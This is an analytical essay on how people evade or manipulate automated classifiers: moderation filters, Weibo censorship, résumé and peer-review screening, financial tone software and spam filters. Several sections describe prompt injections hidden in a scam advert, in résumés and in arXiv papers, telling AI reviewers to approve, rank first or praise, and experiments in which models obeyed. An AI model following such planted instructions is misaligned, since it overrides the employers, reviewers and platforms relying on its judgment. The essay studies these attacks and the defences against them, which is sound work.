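In communities that promote eating disorders, the people who want to read the banned material are the ones the rules are meant to protect. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) gives the example of users writing "th!nsp0" for "thinspo", material that encourages extreme thinness. When platforms ban a term, users create another. They also use pictures and sound, including images of deer and fawns that romanticise frailty. A system that checks only text will miss these.

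### What people's own alterations show

Examples like these are easy to find but hard to count. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) collected many more from over 18 million texts, including social media posts, news comments and search queries. Their software grouped words that sound alike, treating symbols such as "0" and "@" as the letters they resemble, then searched each group for spellings close to a given word. It found more than 600,000 variants.

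They also checked whether people use the misspellings that earlier attack software produces. For the Reddit test, they generated variants of five common offensive words and counted those that at least 50 commenters had used. For the news test, they searched 34 million comments for variants of more than 3,000 offensive words.

| Source of the altered words | Found on Reddit | Found in news comments |
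|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |
| Le and colleagues' collection | 82.4% | 55.7% |

The first three are attack programs that researchers designed. VIPER uses accented characters, and DeepWordBug used lookalike characters in this test. Commenters hardly ever used either. The collection's high score is less surprising, because the collection consists of words that people had already written.

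Many of the human alterations had little to do with evasion. People wrote "democRATs" to insult a party, stretched "dirty" to "diiirty" for emphasis and broke "depression" into "de-pres-sion". Some of the collection's 600,000 entries are probably accidental typos. The collection records what people wrote but not why, so it doesn't show how many entries were evasion attempts.

These spellings can confuse a classifier whatever the reason for them. Le and colleagues took 200 toxic comments, replaced words at random with variants from their collection, and tested Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service used by publishers and platforms including the New York Times and Reddit. What they call its precision fell from 0.95 on the original comments to 0.82 when half of each comment was altered. Since all the comments were toxic, this presumably means the share that Perspective caught. The figure fell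 to 0.12 when software chose the most damaging alterations and could also use TextBugger's misspellings. The random test is closer to a person typing a familiar misspelling, while the 0.12 result describes an attacker who can run a search for the best change.

In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2025) had people verify alterations written by other people, and found that these differ from those in earlier machine-made collections. An earlier version, *NoisyHate* (2023), describes changed spellings as a way for people who post toxic content to evade detection. Le and colleagues' examples suggest that evasion is only one of several reasons people change spellings.

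*Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) tests language models on 500 comments from the Chinese social network RedNote in which users had replaced words with similar-sounding characters, letters or numbers. One comment literally says that a building is sheltered from the wind, but read aloud it suggests that an idiot has gone crazy. Three native speakers labelled the comments, and half of the final set was offensive. The inoffensive alterations typically came from wordplay or typing errors, so a moderator couldn't treat every odd spelling as an insult.

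OpenAI's GPT-4o missed 141 of the 250 offensive comments and wrongly flagged only 6 of the others. The best model, o3-mini, missed 114 and wrongly flagged 19. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its misses to 157, because it carefully analysed the literal meaning. Giving it the text in Pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese sounds in Latin letters, reduced them to 125. Guo and colleagues had dropped comments that were unclear without context, so a real moderator would face harder cases. But they collected comments from the site itself, so they probably missed those that RedNote had already removed. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

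Training models on disguised toxic sentences can also help. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) reports that models trained this way became better at detecting such sentences and did no worse on ordinary text. Researchers wrote the rules used to disguise the sentences, so the result doesn't show how well the models would detect new spellings that users invent.

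### A scam page with instructions for its reviewer

Buyers of illegal goods may be happy to learn a seller's code. A fraudulent seller's customers must not notice that anything is wrong, so the seller has good reason to hide any text meant for the moderation software, as phishers did with harmless text in their emails.

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a page that advertised "military glasses" with a false discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained 24 hidden attempts at prompt injection, aimed at an AI system that reviews adverts. Some of the hidden text included a claim that a compliance team had already validated the advert and an instruction to approve it. The page's creators hid the text in different ways, repeated the command in several languages and labelled the attempts as numbered layers in the code.

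The seller's intent is unusually clear, because a shopper has no use for invisible instructions to approve an advert, whereas a misspelt insult may be a joke or a typo. The wording also shows that the seller wanted a particular decision, so this is decision manipulation as well as filter evasion. The number of attempts suggests that the seller did not know which, if any, would work.

Unit 42 first reported the page in December 2025 and called it the first known real-world case of its kind. It used the word "bypass" in a heading, but wrote below it that it knew of no confirmed success against an ad-checking system in use. The page was online, but Unit 42 did not show that an advertising platform had reviewed it, let alone approved it because of the hidden text.

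Attempts to get past AI moderation made up 9.5% of the web-based prompt injections that Unit 42 detected, although a label on its chart gives 5.5%. Neither figure includes injections that Unit 42 missed. Many of the other detected injections were harmless, such as instructions to produce irrelevant text.

### Homophones on Sina Weibo

People who evade state censorship may face a government as well as a platform. On Sina Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, users protested against censorship by writing about river crabs. The Chinese word for "river crab" sounds almost the same as the word for "harmonise", which was slang for censoring. Such words evade censorship until the censors add them to their blocklist.

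In *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015) tested whether software could keep producing new homophones for censored words. They took 608 posts that Weibo had censored and replaced the likely forbidden words with characters that sound alike. The software chose at random among common characters, so the same forbidden word could have many replacements. They then posted the original and altered versions from twelve new accounts and checked every minute for 48 hours whether other users could still see them.

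| What happened to the posts | Original wording | Homophones |
|---|---|---|
| Posted | 608 | 608 |
| Became visible to others | 552 | 576 |
| Removed while the account stayed active | 31 | 177 |
| Disappeared in other ways, such as with a closed account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

More of the altered posts than the originals became visible, a statistically significant difference. By the end of the 48 hours, the number of posts censored did not differ significantly. The main benefit was that altered posts stayed up longer. Among posts removed from active accounts, the altered ones lasted 3.94 hours on average, compared with 1.3 hours for the originals. Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues suggest the extra time would give more people a chance to read and forward them.

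That threefold difference is less reliable than it seems. It comes from comparing 177 altered posts with only 31 originals, and it leaves out the 195 originals that disappeared in other ways. Six of the twelve accounts were blocked or frozen during the experiment, so what happened to a post depended partly on which account it came from. The accounts also had no followers, and many of the posts were about old topics, which may be why more than half of the originals survived a second time.

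Three native speakers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small tasks, read each altered post. For 605 of the 608 posts, most of them reported no difficulty understanding the content. They guessed all the original words in only about 30% of readings, which suggests that people can follow the general meaning without recovering every word. The instructions told them that some words were homophones, a hint that ordinary readers wouldn't get, but they also lacked the context that a writer's regular followers would have.

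Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues then estimated how much work it would take censors to respond. Blocking all the homophones of one forbidden word would catch about 47,000 innocent posts a day. For the 422 forbidden words in their data, the total would be nearly 20 million, or a fifth of everything posted on the site. If people checked the posts at a rate of 50 a minute, each forbidden word would need more than 15 hours of work a day. The estimate assumes that censors match words and then have people check the results. A language model that reads whole sentences could do some of that checking for censors, as it can for platforms, but the RedNote results suggest that the models of early 2025 would still have missed many homophones.

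### Protection, censorship and error

The same change of spelling can do harm or good, depending on what the filter would have blocked. "Th!nsp0" evades a rule that protects people with eating disorders, and a disguised insult reaches someone the platform was trying to shield. A homophone can let people discuss a topic their government has forbidden, and "seggs" can keep a filter from wrongly blocking a doctor's video about anatomy. Readers' willingness to cooperate doesn't distinguish the harmful cases from the good ones, since people with eating disorders may be as eager to read a disguised post as citizens are to read censored news.

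Sometimes writers can't tell whether a platform rule or a government is blocking them. The Hindustan Times also interviewed Arpit Sharma, who makes videos about Indian politics and lost two of them on Instagram after criticising a politician. During protests in July 2026, he edited each script with a possible takedown in mind, added phrases such as "peaceful demonstration" and kept his hashtags general. Indian law lets the government order platforms to block content for reasons of national security and public order, and Sharma finds the law vague enough to make creators wary. Like Narendra, he chose safer words without knowing which of the original ones would have caused trouble.

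Legitimate evasion has drawbacks for readers too. Gensane warns that replacing a word such as "suicide" with an emoji or a euphemism can make the reality harder to recognise or make it seem trivial. Such evasion also makes people with worse motives somewhat harder to detect, because a coded word that thousands of harmless users have adopted is weak evidence of abuse.

A platform can train its classifier to recognize the new spellings, which makes evasion harder for harassers and sellers. But if the classifier still can't distinguish a lesson from pornography, the same training also catches educators who adopted those spellings to avoid being wrongly flagged. TikTok creators were already complaining of this in 2022. A classifier that handled context better would help educators, who would no longer need the disguised spellings, but harassers would have as much reason as before to look for new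 ones.

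## Who tries to manipulate automated decisions about themselves or their products?

Job applicants, researchers and companies that manipulate automated decisions often need a favorable result, whereas someone evading a moderation filter only needs the software to miss something in a post. An applicant wants to be near the top of a list, a researcher wants a paper accepted, and a company wants its annual report classified as good news. The operator can't treat the submission itself as suspicious, because these people usually have a legitimate reason to submit the text. Employers ask for résumés, for example, and conferences ask for papers. Some of the people who manipulate the result would have deserved a good one anyway.

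The harm often falls on competitors. If one applicant moves up four places in a ranking, four other people each move down one, and they will probably never find out why.

### Paying to cross a threshold

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with a university that wants to predict which applicants will do well. The number of books in the parents' home is a good predictor, but parents who learn this can fill the attic with unread books. Hardt and colleagues call this gaming, which they define as using methods that, "while not dishonest or against the rules", give an unintended advantage.

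They model it as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier *f* that gives 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Contestant starts with features *x* and can change them to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*), so the best choice is the *y* that maximises

*f*(*y*) − *c*(*x*, *y*).

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so Contestant makes a change only if it can be accepted at a cost of less than 2. In the model, gaming doesn't make anyone better qualified, so Jury wants its decisions to match Contestant's original features.

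Suppose instead that passing is worth 10, scores run from 0 to 1, and raising a score costs 40 per point. Raising it by 0.25 costs 10, so anyone less than 0.25 below the threshold will raise their score to reach it. If a university wants to admit only people whose original score is at least 0.50 and sets its threshold there, everyone between 0.25 and 0.50 will also get in. The university can keep them out by raising the threshold to 0.75.

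| Original score | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (unqualified) | Pays 8, gets in | Would have to pay 18, stays out |
| 0.45 (unqualified) | Pays 2, gets in | Would have to pay 12, stays out |
| 0.60 (qualified) | Pays nothing, gets in | Pays 6, gets in |
| 0.80 (qualified) | Pays nothing, gets in | Pays nothing, gets in |

The higher threshold makes all four decisions correct. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) points out that manipulation reduces the decision-maker's accuracy only when unqualified people do it, since a qualified person who manipulates still gets the right decision. But the applicant with 0.60, who already deserved a place, now has to pay 6 to game the score or be rejected.

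### The burden on honest applicants

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this the social burden: the average cost that qualified people would have to bear to be accepted, whether or not they choose to bear it. If qualified applicants in the example are spread evenly between 0.50 and 1, the burden is zero at a threshold of 0.50 and 2.5 at 0.75. At 0.90 it is 6.4, and the university also makes more mistakes, because the cost of crossing is now too high for qualified applicants below 0.65.

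Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds for a broad class of costs. As the threshold rises, the institution's accuracy improves up to a point and then declines, but the social burden never falls. Any threshold that gives the institution better results than ignoring gaming also puts a larger burden on qualified people. They argue that institutions should often choose a threshold between the two extremes, and give the example of disaster aid, where the people who qualify may be the least able to raise their scores.

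The burden is also unequal. Suppose raising a score by one point costs one group of applicants 40 and a second group 80. At a threshold of 0.75, an applicant from the second group with a score of 0.60 would have to pay 12 for something worth 10, and so stays out, while an equally qualified applicant from the first group pays 6 and gets in. Milli and colleagues give the example of social media accounts that want to count as influential, where wealthy people can buy followers. Groups can also start from different scores. In a sample of 301,536 US credit scores, Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. Under a simple model of costs, raising the lending threshold widened the gap in burden between the two groups.

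Hardt and colleagues doubt that an institution can reliably prevent manipulation by keeping its criteria secret, because information leaks and outsiders can often learn a classifier from its decisions. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) assumes that people who don't know the classifier will still try to improve their result. Secrecy can also increase the institution's own errors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) calls this increase the "price of opacity" and identifies conditions under which it is positive, meaning that the institution would make fewer errors if it published its classifier.

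These models fit exam scores and credit ratings better than they fit hidden text. In the example, an applicant with a low score needs more effort to reach the threshold than one with a high score, so a higher threshold keeps out the unqualified. But pasting a hidden sentence into a résumé takes the same small effort whatever the applicant's qualifications. If the sentence worked reliably, raising the threshold would only make things harder for people who didn't use it.

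### Hidden keywords in résumés

Some job applicants hide text from recruiters in their résumés. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés from the recruiting platform hireEZ for text that software could extract but a person couldn't see, such as white letters on a white page. A language model then classified the hidden text in 2,030 résumés, about 1%, as an attempt to manipulate screening.

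This share could be too high or too low, although Zhang and colleagues call it a conservative lower bound. Their manual checks suggest that about 14% of the flagged résumés were false alarms, which would reduce the share to 0.9%. They also found no hidden text in 100 résumés that two detectors had passed, but that sample is too small to rule out a large undercount. If the detectors had missed hidden text in 1% of the résumés they passed, which would roughly double the total, a sample of 100 would still contain no misses 37% of the time.

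Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction. Applicants had hidden lists of skills, extra work experience or requirements copied from the job advert. Zhang and colleagues count this as prompt injection. Under the narrower definition, which covers only text that a model treats as an instruction, about 140 of the 196,682 résumés qualify, or one in 1,400. Press coverage has confused the two definitions. Black Enterprise's *Job Seekers Use Hidden Resume Prompts To Outsmart AI Screeners* (2026) reported that at least 1% of the résumés contained concealed instructions.

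Applicants were also hiding keywords in résumés before language models screened them. In the longer of the two datasets, between 0.6% and 0.8% of résumés contained hidden text from late 2019 to the end of 2023, when many systems simply matched keywords. The share rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suspect that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of getting caught caused the fall, but they have no direct evidence for either. In the other dataset, the estimated number of manipulated résumés kept growing as the share fell, because more people were applying.

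Applicants stand to gain an interview, and possibly a job. Zhang and colleagues had no data on hiring decisions, so they can't say whether the hidden text helped anyone. Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a related question in the laboratory in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*. They asked two models to rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job, then added one sentence to one résumé. The sentence was either descriptive, calling the applicant exceptionally well qualified, or instructive, telling the model to rate the applicant above everyone else regardless of the résumé's content. They used two applicant pools, one in which all ten had five years of experience and another in which five had five years and five had ten.

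| Model | Added sentence | Places gained, equal pool | Places gained by a less experienced applicant, mixed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Descriptive | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Instructive | 4.1 | 6.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Descriptive | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Instructive | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Baxi and colleagues conclude that weaker candidates can occasionally outrank stronger ones. The gain of 6.5 places they report for DeepSeek with an explicit instruction suggests that, in that case, it happened most of the time. If the model had first ranked the five most experienced applicants above the others, a less experienced one would have started in eighth place on average, and that gain would move them to first or second. However, experience was the only measure of quality, and all ten applicants met the advertised minimum of five years.

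When several applicants added the same sentence, each gained less, and the benefit approached zero once about 80% of them did. The average place in a pool of ten is always 5.5, so if all ten use the trick, their average gain has to be zero. The smaller benefit therefore doesn't show that the model had become harder to fool. The few who don't use the trick presumably drop to the bottom, which gives honest applicants a reason to copy the others.

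Employers have also found explicit instructions to AI systems in job applications. People Matters' *Job seekers are hiding AI prompts in resumes to influence hiring decisions* relays a Business Insider report about an application for a legal and compliance job, in which about 1,500 characters of white text instructed AI systems to classify the applicant as highly qualified. One recruiter doubted that such tricks help much, because recruiters often read applications in batches and stop when they have enough good candidates. Avery Swartz, an AI educator interviewed in NOW Toronto's *Can gaming AI hiring systems help you land a job?* (2026), said that whether they work depends entirely on the employer's system, which might amount to someone pasting a pile of applications into ChatGPT.

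### Papers with instructions for their reviewers

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 such manuscripts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained a detailed outline for the review, listing strengths to praise and restricting the weaknesses to trivial points such as figure formatting. Lin found none on four other preprint sites. The real number is probably higher, because authors could hide an instruction in the version they submit to a conference and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

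Researchers who hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers want acceptance at a competitive conference. ICLR (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, accepted 5,355 of its 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%. A hidden instruction can work only if a reviewer has an AI read the paper, and many apparently do. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), the detection company Pangram judged 21% of the reviews for that conference to be fully AI-generated. Papers received about four reviews on average, so about 60% of them would have received at least one AI-generated review if these were distributed at random.

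Experiments show that instructions hidden in a paper can raise the ratings it gets from language models. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models review 898 conference papers, with and without a hidden instruction to write only a positive review. They disguised the instruction with a special font, so that a person saw ordinary text while software extracted the instruction. It raised weak papers to acceptance-level ratings in a substantial fraction of cases, though the effect varied sharply between model families. Some models rated papers generously even without a hidden instruction. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave papers from the NeurIPS 2022 conference an average of 2.43 points more than human reviewers did on a ten-point scale. In Lin's test, hidden prompts had no effect when the user explicitly asked the model for criticism.

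One author planned to withdraw an affected paper. Others defended the instructions as a trap for lazy reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would use an instruction that doesn't benefit the author, such as one to review a different paper. All 18 instructions favoured the authors. Many were nearly identical, though, which suggests that some authors had copied a template without much thought.

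The organisers of ICML, another large machine-learning conference, also rejected the excuse. In a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), they called hidden prompts for favourable reviews scientific misconduct, even though ICML didn't allow its reviewers to use language models. They compared it to offering a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* now says that an author may lose all their submissions over a prompt injection, whether or not their co-authors knew about it. ICML also tells reviewers that its chairs will run detectors for such text.

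ICML then used the same technique on its reviewers. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) describes how the organisers hid an instruction in every submitted paper for language models to include two particular phrases in their reviews. They picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a reviewer was extremely unlikely to use both by chance. The phrases exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. As a penalty, ICML rejected 497 papers that 398 of these reviewers had submitted.

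This is also the best evidence that hidden instructions affect real reviews. In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instructions over 80% of the time, and 795 submitted reviews then contained the planted phrases. A model might be more likely to refuse an instruction to raise a score than one to include a phrase. But the organisers' instructions clearly reached the models reviewers used, and the reviewers submitted the results without noticing.

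NeurIPS used similar hidden prompts in 2026. In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the computer scientist Sören Auer says he initially rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the prompt. He changed his mind after finding a hidden prompt in a second paper. Auer and others object that such traps treat reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, reports that researchers overwhelmingly supported it.

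### Students, essay graders and AI-text detectors

Teachers were already using this kind of trap on students. Lin describes assignments with invisible instructions to mention "Frankenstein" and "banana". These words would appear in the essay if a student pasted the assignment into a chatbot and handed in the answer unread. A student can avoid the trap by reading the essay first. Agarwal and colleagues concede that their method was also easy to get around and may have caught only the most careless reviewers.

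Many institutions use AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a person or a model wrote a text. A student who hands in a chatbot's essay can reword it until the detector labels it as human-written. This is closer to evasion than to the other cases, because the student only needs the detector not to flag the essay. It harms classmates who did the work themselves, especially if the teacher grades on a curve. As with spam, a count of detected cases leaves out the texts that got through, so Pangram's 21% could be too low. It could also be too high because of false alarms.

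Honest students may also have a reason to reword their essays. NeurIPS cites audits that put the false positive rate of Pangram, an AI-text detector, below 0.1%. Even at 0.1%, a university that checked 100,000 honest essays would wrongly flag 100. ICLR called the accuracy of AI-text detectors far from perfect. It ran two on every review, told the senior reviewers in charge when both classified a review as entirely AI-generated, and left the decision to them. If a school acts on the detector's result alone, a student whose style the detector tends to flag could have the same motive for rewording as the TikTok creators who write "seggs" in educational videos.

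Automated essay scoring gives students a more direct reason to manipulate the result, since a higher score may mean a better grade or a university place. If the software rewards length and unusual words, a student who knows this can add a paragraph of impressive but empty sentences, much as parents in Hardt and colleagues' example buy unread books. This breaks no rule, but it puts students who made the same argument briefly at a disadvantage and teaches the writer to pad. If a language model does the grading, a student could also hide an instruction to it in the essay. The results with résumés and papers suggest this could work, but they are not evidence that students do it.

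### Sellers and recommendation systems

Sellers want software to recommend their products because customers are more likely to buy what they see first. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to exchange advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. They presumably gained sales, at the expense of readers who got worse suggestions and writers who didn't know the tricks. The example also shows that people can learn about a secret classifier by pooling their experience, even if none of them could work it out alone.

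A shop could hide text in its product pages to manipulate an AI assistant that reads them before recommending a product. The customer would see only the assistant's recommendation. According to Lin, the researcher Arvind Narayanan showed in March 2023 that hidden text on personal web pages could make an early chatbot, Microsoft's Bing, give false information. The fraudulent "military glasses" page that Unit 42 found had a similar commercial aim, but its hidden instructions were for a system that approves adverts.

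### Annual reports for machine readers

Companies have long tried to make their annual reports sound positive. Investors now rely heavily on software to check these reports for signs of trouble. According to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), automated downloads of US companies' annual and quarterly reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to around 165 million in 2016.

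Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, studied whether companies had changed their language in response. In 2011, the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that signal bad news in financial documents, which investors' software could use to score a report's tone. If companies were writing for such software, those with many machine readers should have used the listed words less after 2011, relative to companies with few. Cao and colleagues found this pattern. Comparing the two groups helps to rule out general changes in the economy as the cause, since these would have affected both.

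Cao and colleagues report that the effect was stronger among companies that needed outside financing or faced less risk of lawsuits. The strategic classification model would predict this, since needing financing gives a company more to gain from a positive score and a lower risk of lawsuits gives it less to lose. Executives may also have changed how they speak. At companies with many machine readers, audio software rated their speech as more positive and excited.

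This case has the best evidence of all these that people changed their behaviour because of a particular published criterion. The evidence is statistical, though, so it can't show why any one company dropped a word. Companies stand to make a better impression on investors and perhaps get cheaper financing. Investors lose if the software gives them a rosier picture than the facts justify, and a competitor that describes the same problems bluntly may look worse than it is. Cao and colleagues say in a summary of the work that this feedback could improve the spread of information but also lead to manipulation and collusion.

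### Where adaptation ends and deception begins

Few people would object to an applicant studying for an admissions test because a university requires it, since studying can improve the ability the test is meant to measure. Taking easier classes to raise an average grade is harder to defend, because the student doesn't become more able. But the grades are real, and the university can check how hard the classes were. It is also partly responsible for using a criterion that rewards taking easier classes.

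One useful test for manipulative text is whether the writer would mind if a person saw it. An applicant who visibly uses the job advert's terms for skills they have makes the résumé easier to evaluate. If they put the same words in white letters, the recruiter can't see them to ask about them, and if the applicant lacks the skills, the hidden list is also a lie. Zhang and colleagues' detectors can find hidden text but can't determine whether it is true. Some of the applicants they counted may have put real qualifications in hidden text because they feared that keyword software would otherwise overlook them.

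Hidden instructions are easier to judge than lists of skills, because a list is at least evidence about the applicant, while an order to rank someone first has nothing to do with their qualifications. An applicant who hides such an order is also trying to take the decision away from the employer, so ICML's comparison with bribery is apt. Lin is more cautious and calls hidden prompts in papers a "questionable research practice", which is less serious than outright misconduct, because the authors' intentions may have ranged from careless copying to deliberate fraud.

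Acceptable ways of writing an application can sway a model as much as unacceptable ones. In the test by Baxi and colleagues, plain self-praise moved an applicant up about four places with DeepSeek, slightly more than an explicit instruction did in the same pool. An applicant could print such praise in normal type without breaking any rule, and a human recruiter would ignore it. The sensible remedy is to fix the screening. Baxi and colleagues suggest relying less on applicants' descriptions of themselves and looking more carefully at applicants near the cut-off.

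Some people blame the employers entirely. The recruiter Deepali Vyas, quoted by Black Enterprise, argues that automated filters reject good candidates with unusual careers, and that a process which can't tell a great candidate from a "well-prompted one" is itself the problem. A bad filter does give qualified people a reason to manipulate it, but those who succeed may take places from other good candidates whom the filter treats just as badly and who didn't cheat.

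## When is an attack worth its cost?

Hiding a sentence in a résumé takes a minute, and a single job offer would be worth far more than that effort. Spammers have a harder calculation because they pay a little for each of several million messages. Most of these never reach a reader, so a few sales have to cover the cost of them all. Whether spam is profitable depends on more than the filter's accuracy, and defenders can change some of the other factors more easily.

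### A spammer's profit

For someone who sends messages in bulk,

profit = *Nprv* − *cN* − *F*.

*N* is the number of messages, *p* is the share that gets past the filter, *r* is the share of delivered messages that lead to a response such as a purchase, and *v* is the revenue from each response. Sending one message costs *c*, and preparing the campaign, including any work on disguising the text, costs *F*.

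Suppose a spammer sends 10 million adverts at $60 per million and spends $200 on preparation, for a total of $800. One in 10,000 people who receive the advert buys something for $100, and the spammer keeps half. The sending price and commission are realistic for their time. *The economics of spam*, a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a retail price of $60 per million and a usual commission of 30 to 50%. The other numbers are invented.

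| Share that passes the filter | Sales | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | $1,500 | $700 |
| 2% | 20 | $1,000 | $200 |
| 1.6% | 16 | $800 | $0 |
| 1.5% | 15 | $750 | −$50 |
| 1% | 10 | $500 | −$300 |

Raising a spam filter's catch rate from 98% to 98.5% is a small change by the usual measure, but it cuts the spam that gets through by a quarter, which turns the spammer's $200 profit into a $50 loss.

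The spammer could recover that loss by sending more messages. At a pass rate of 1.5%, every extra million messages brings in $75 and costs $60, so a campaign of 20 million would make $100 overall. Below 1.2%, each message costs more than it earns on average, so no volume would make the campaign profitable. Spammers who still profit on each message therefore tend to send as many as they can.

By the same formula, a disguise that raises the pass rate from 1.5% to 2% increases profit only if it puts off fewer than a quarter of the readers who would have bought. That limit is lower if the disguise takes work.

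### What one botnet earned in 2008

Outsiders can find out what spammers charge, but the response rate is harder to measure because it depends on what millions of people do with their email. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured it from inside Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely). Storm's operators used some infected machines to relay instructions to the ones that sent spam. The researchers ran eight of these relays and edited the instructions passing through them so that some of the spam linked to harmless copies of the advertised websites. This let them count visitors without sending any spam of their own.

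One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. Another promised an electronic postcard and tried to get readers to run a program that would have added their computers to the botnet.

| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses targeted | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 |
| Messages accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 21,100,000 |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Attempted purchases, or programs run | 28 | 316 |

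The pharmacy campaign got one attempted purchase for every 12.4 million messages. The postcard campaign got one infection for every 265,000, presumably because people are much more willing to open a free postcard than to place a $100 order. Both campaigns used the same botnet in the same spring, so spam has no single response rate.

Nobody bought anything, because the copied pharmacy returned an error when a visitor clicked on the checkout. Kanich and colleagues counted each such click as a sale, though some of those visitors might have changed their minds or had a card declined. The count of 28 in one month is also small. If purchases arrive at random, it is compatible with a true monthly average between about 19 and 40.

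The share of messages that reached an inbox is known only partly, from test accounts. About one message in 14,600 reached the inbox at Gmail and none did at Hotmail, while a commercial filter at the researchers' university let through one in 760. If every recipient had been as well protected as Gmail's users, only about 24,000 pharmacy adverts would have reached an inbox, and 44% of them would have had to produce a visit. That rate is too high to believe, even if some people clicked on messages in their junk folders, so most of the visitors must have had weaker filters. Kanich and colleagues found many small mail providers that seemed to have no effective protection. Spammers can therefore keep earning money even when the best filters improve greatly, if enough people use bad ones.

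The 28 orders came to $2,731.88. At the retail price of about $80 per million messages, sending the pharmacy spam would have cost around $27,800, and the spammer would probably have had to give half of the revenue to the pharmacy's operators. The campaign would have lost more than $26,000. Since Storm kept sending the spam, Kanich and colleagues suspected that the botnet's owners were advertising for their own profit and paid far less than the retail price. As evidence, they note that the pharmacy campaign and the campaigns to infect new machines used nearly identical mixes of addresses.

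The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet. Scaling up from that share, they calculated that the pharmacy spam would have brought in about $7,000 a day, or $3.5 million a year if it had run continuously. They called this extrapolation dangerous because it relied on so few sales, and warned other researchers against applying their rates to other campaigns. They concluded more cautiously that the profit margin might be thin enough for new defences to hurt spammers.

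In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) used measurements of this kind to estimate that spammers and the merchants they advertise gross around $200 million a year worldwide, while spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion. The harm is about 100 times the revenue, even though it is counted in only one country, so an attack can be very expensive for everyone else even when it is barely worth the attacker's effort.

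These figures are historical, and Microsoft's and Barracuda's reports on the 2026 campaigns can't update them because they give message counts but no sales figures. Since the estimates were made, cheaper text has probably lowered some costs, and filters that examine much more than words have probably raised others.

### Why a scammer might want to sound implausible

Spammers who sell pills want every customer they can get, since a website handles the orders. Someone who runs an advance-fee scam, in which the victim pays a series of charges to release an imaginary fortune, has to write to each person who replies, often for weeks. Herley (2012) argues in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that this extra work changes what the first email should look like.

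In his model, a fraction *d* of a population of *N* people is "viable", meaning that they will eventually pay. The scammer gains *G* from each of them and loses *C* in wasted effort on each person who replies but never pays. If the email draws in a share *t* of the viable people and a share *f* of the others, the expected return is

[*dtG* − (1 − *d*)*fC*] × *N*.

Corresponding with everybody is profitable only if *d* is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). If 1% of people are viable, a success has to be worth more than 99 times the cost of a failure. Herley guesses that perhaps one person in 10,000 or 100,000, or even fewer, would fall for this scam, so the scammer has to be very selective.

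Suppose a scammer emails a million people, ten of whom could be persuaded to send money. Each victim is worth $2,000, and each fruitless correspondence costs $20. A plausible email brings replies from eight of the ten and from 2,000 other people, so the scammer makes $16,000, spends $40,000 and loses $24,000. A ridiculous email about a Nigerian prince brings replies from only five of the ten, but from only 100 other people, so the scammer makes $10,000, spends $2,000 and earns a profit of $8,000.

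This would explain why 51% of the emails on a website that catalogued such scams mentioned Nigeria, and another 34% some other West African country, long after the story had become a joke. Herley didn't ask any scammers or compare the returns from different emails. The scammers may have had simpler reasons, such as copying a script that had worked for somebody else. His argument shows that an absurd email can be profitable, but not that scammers made it absurd on purpose.

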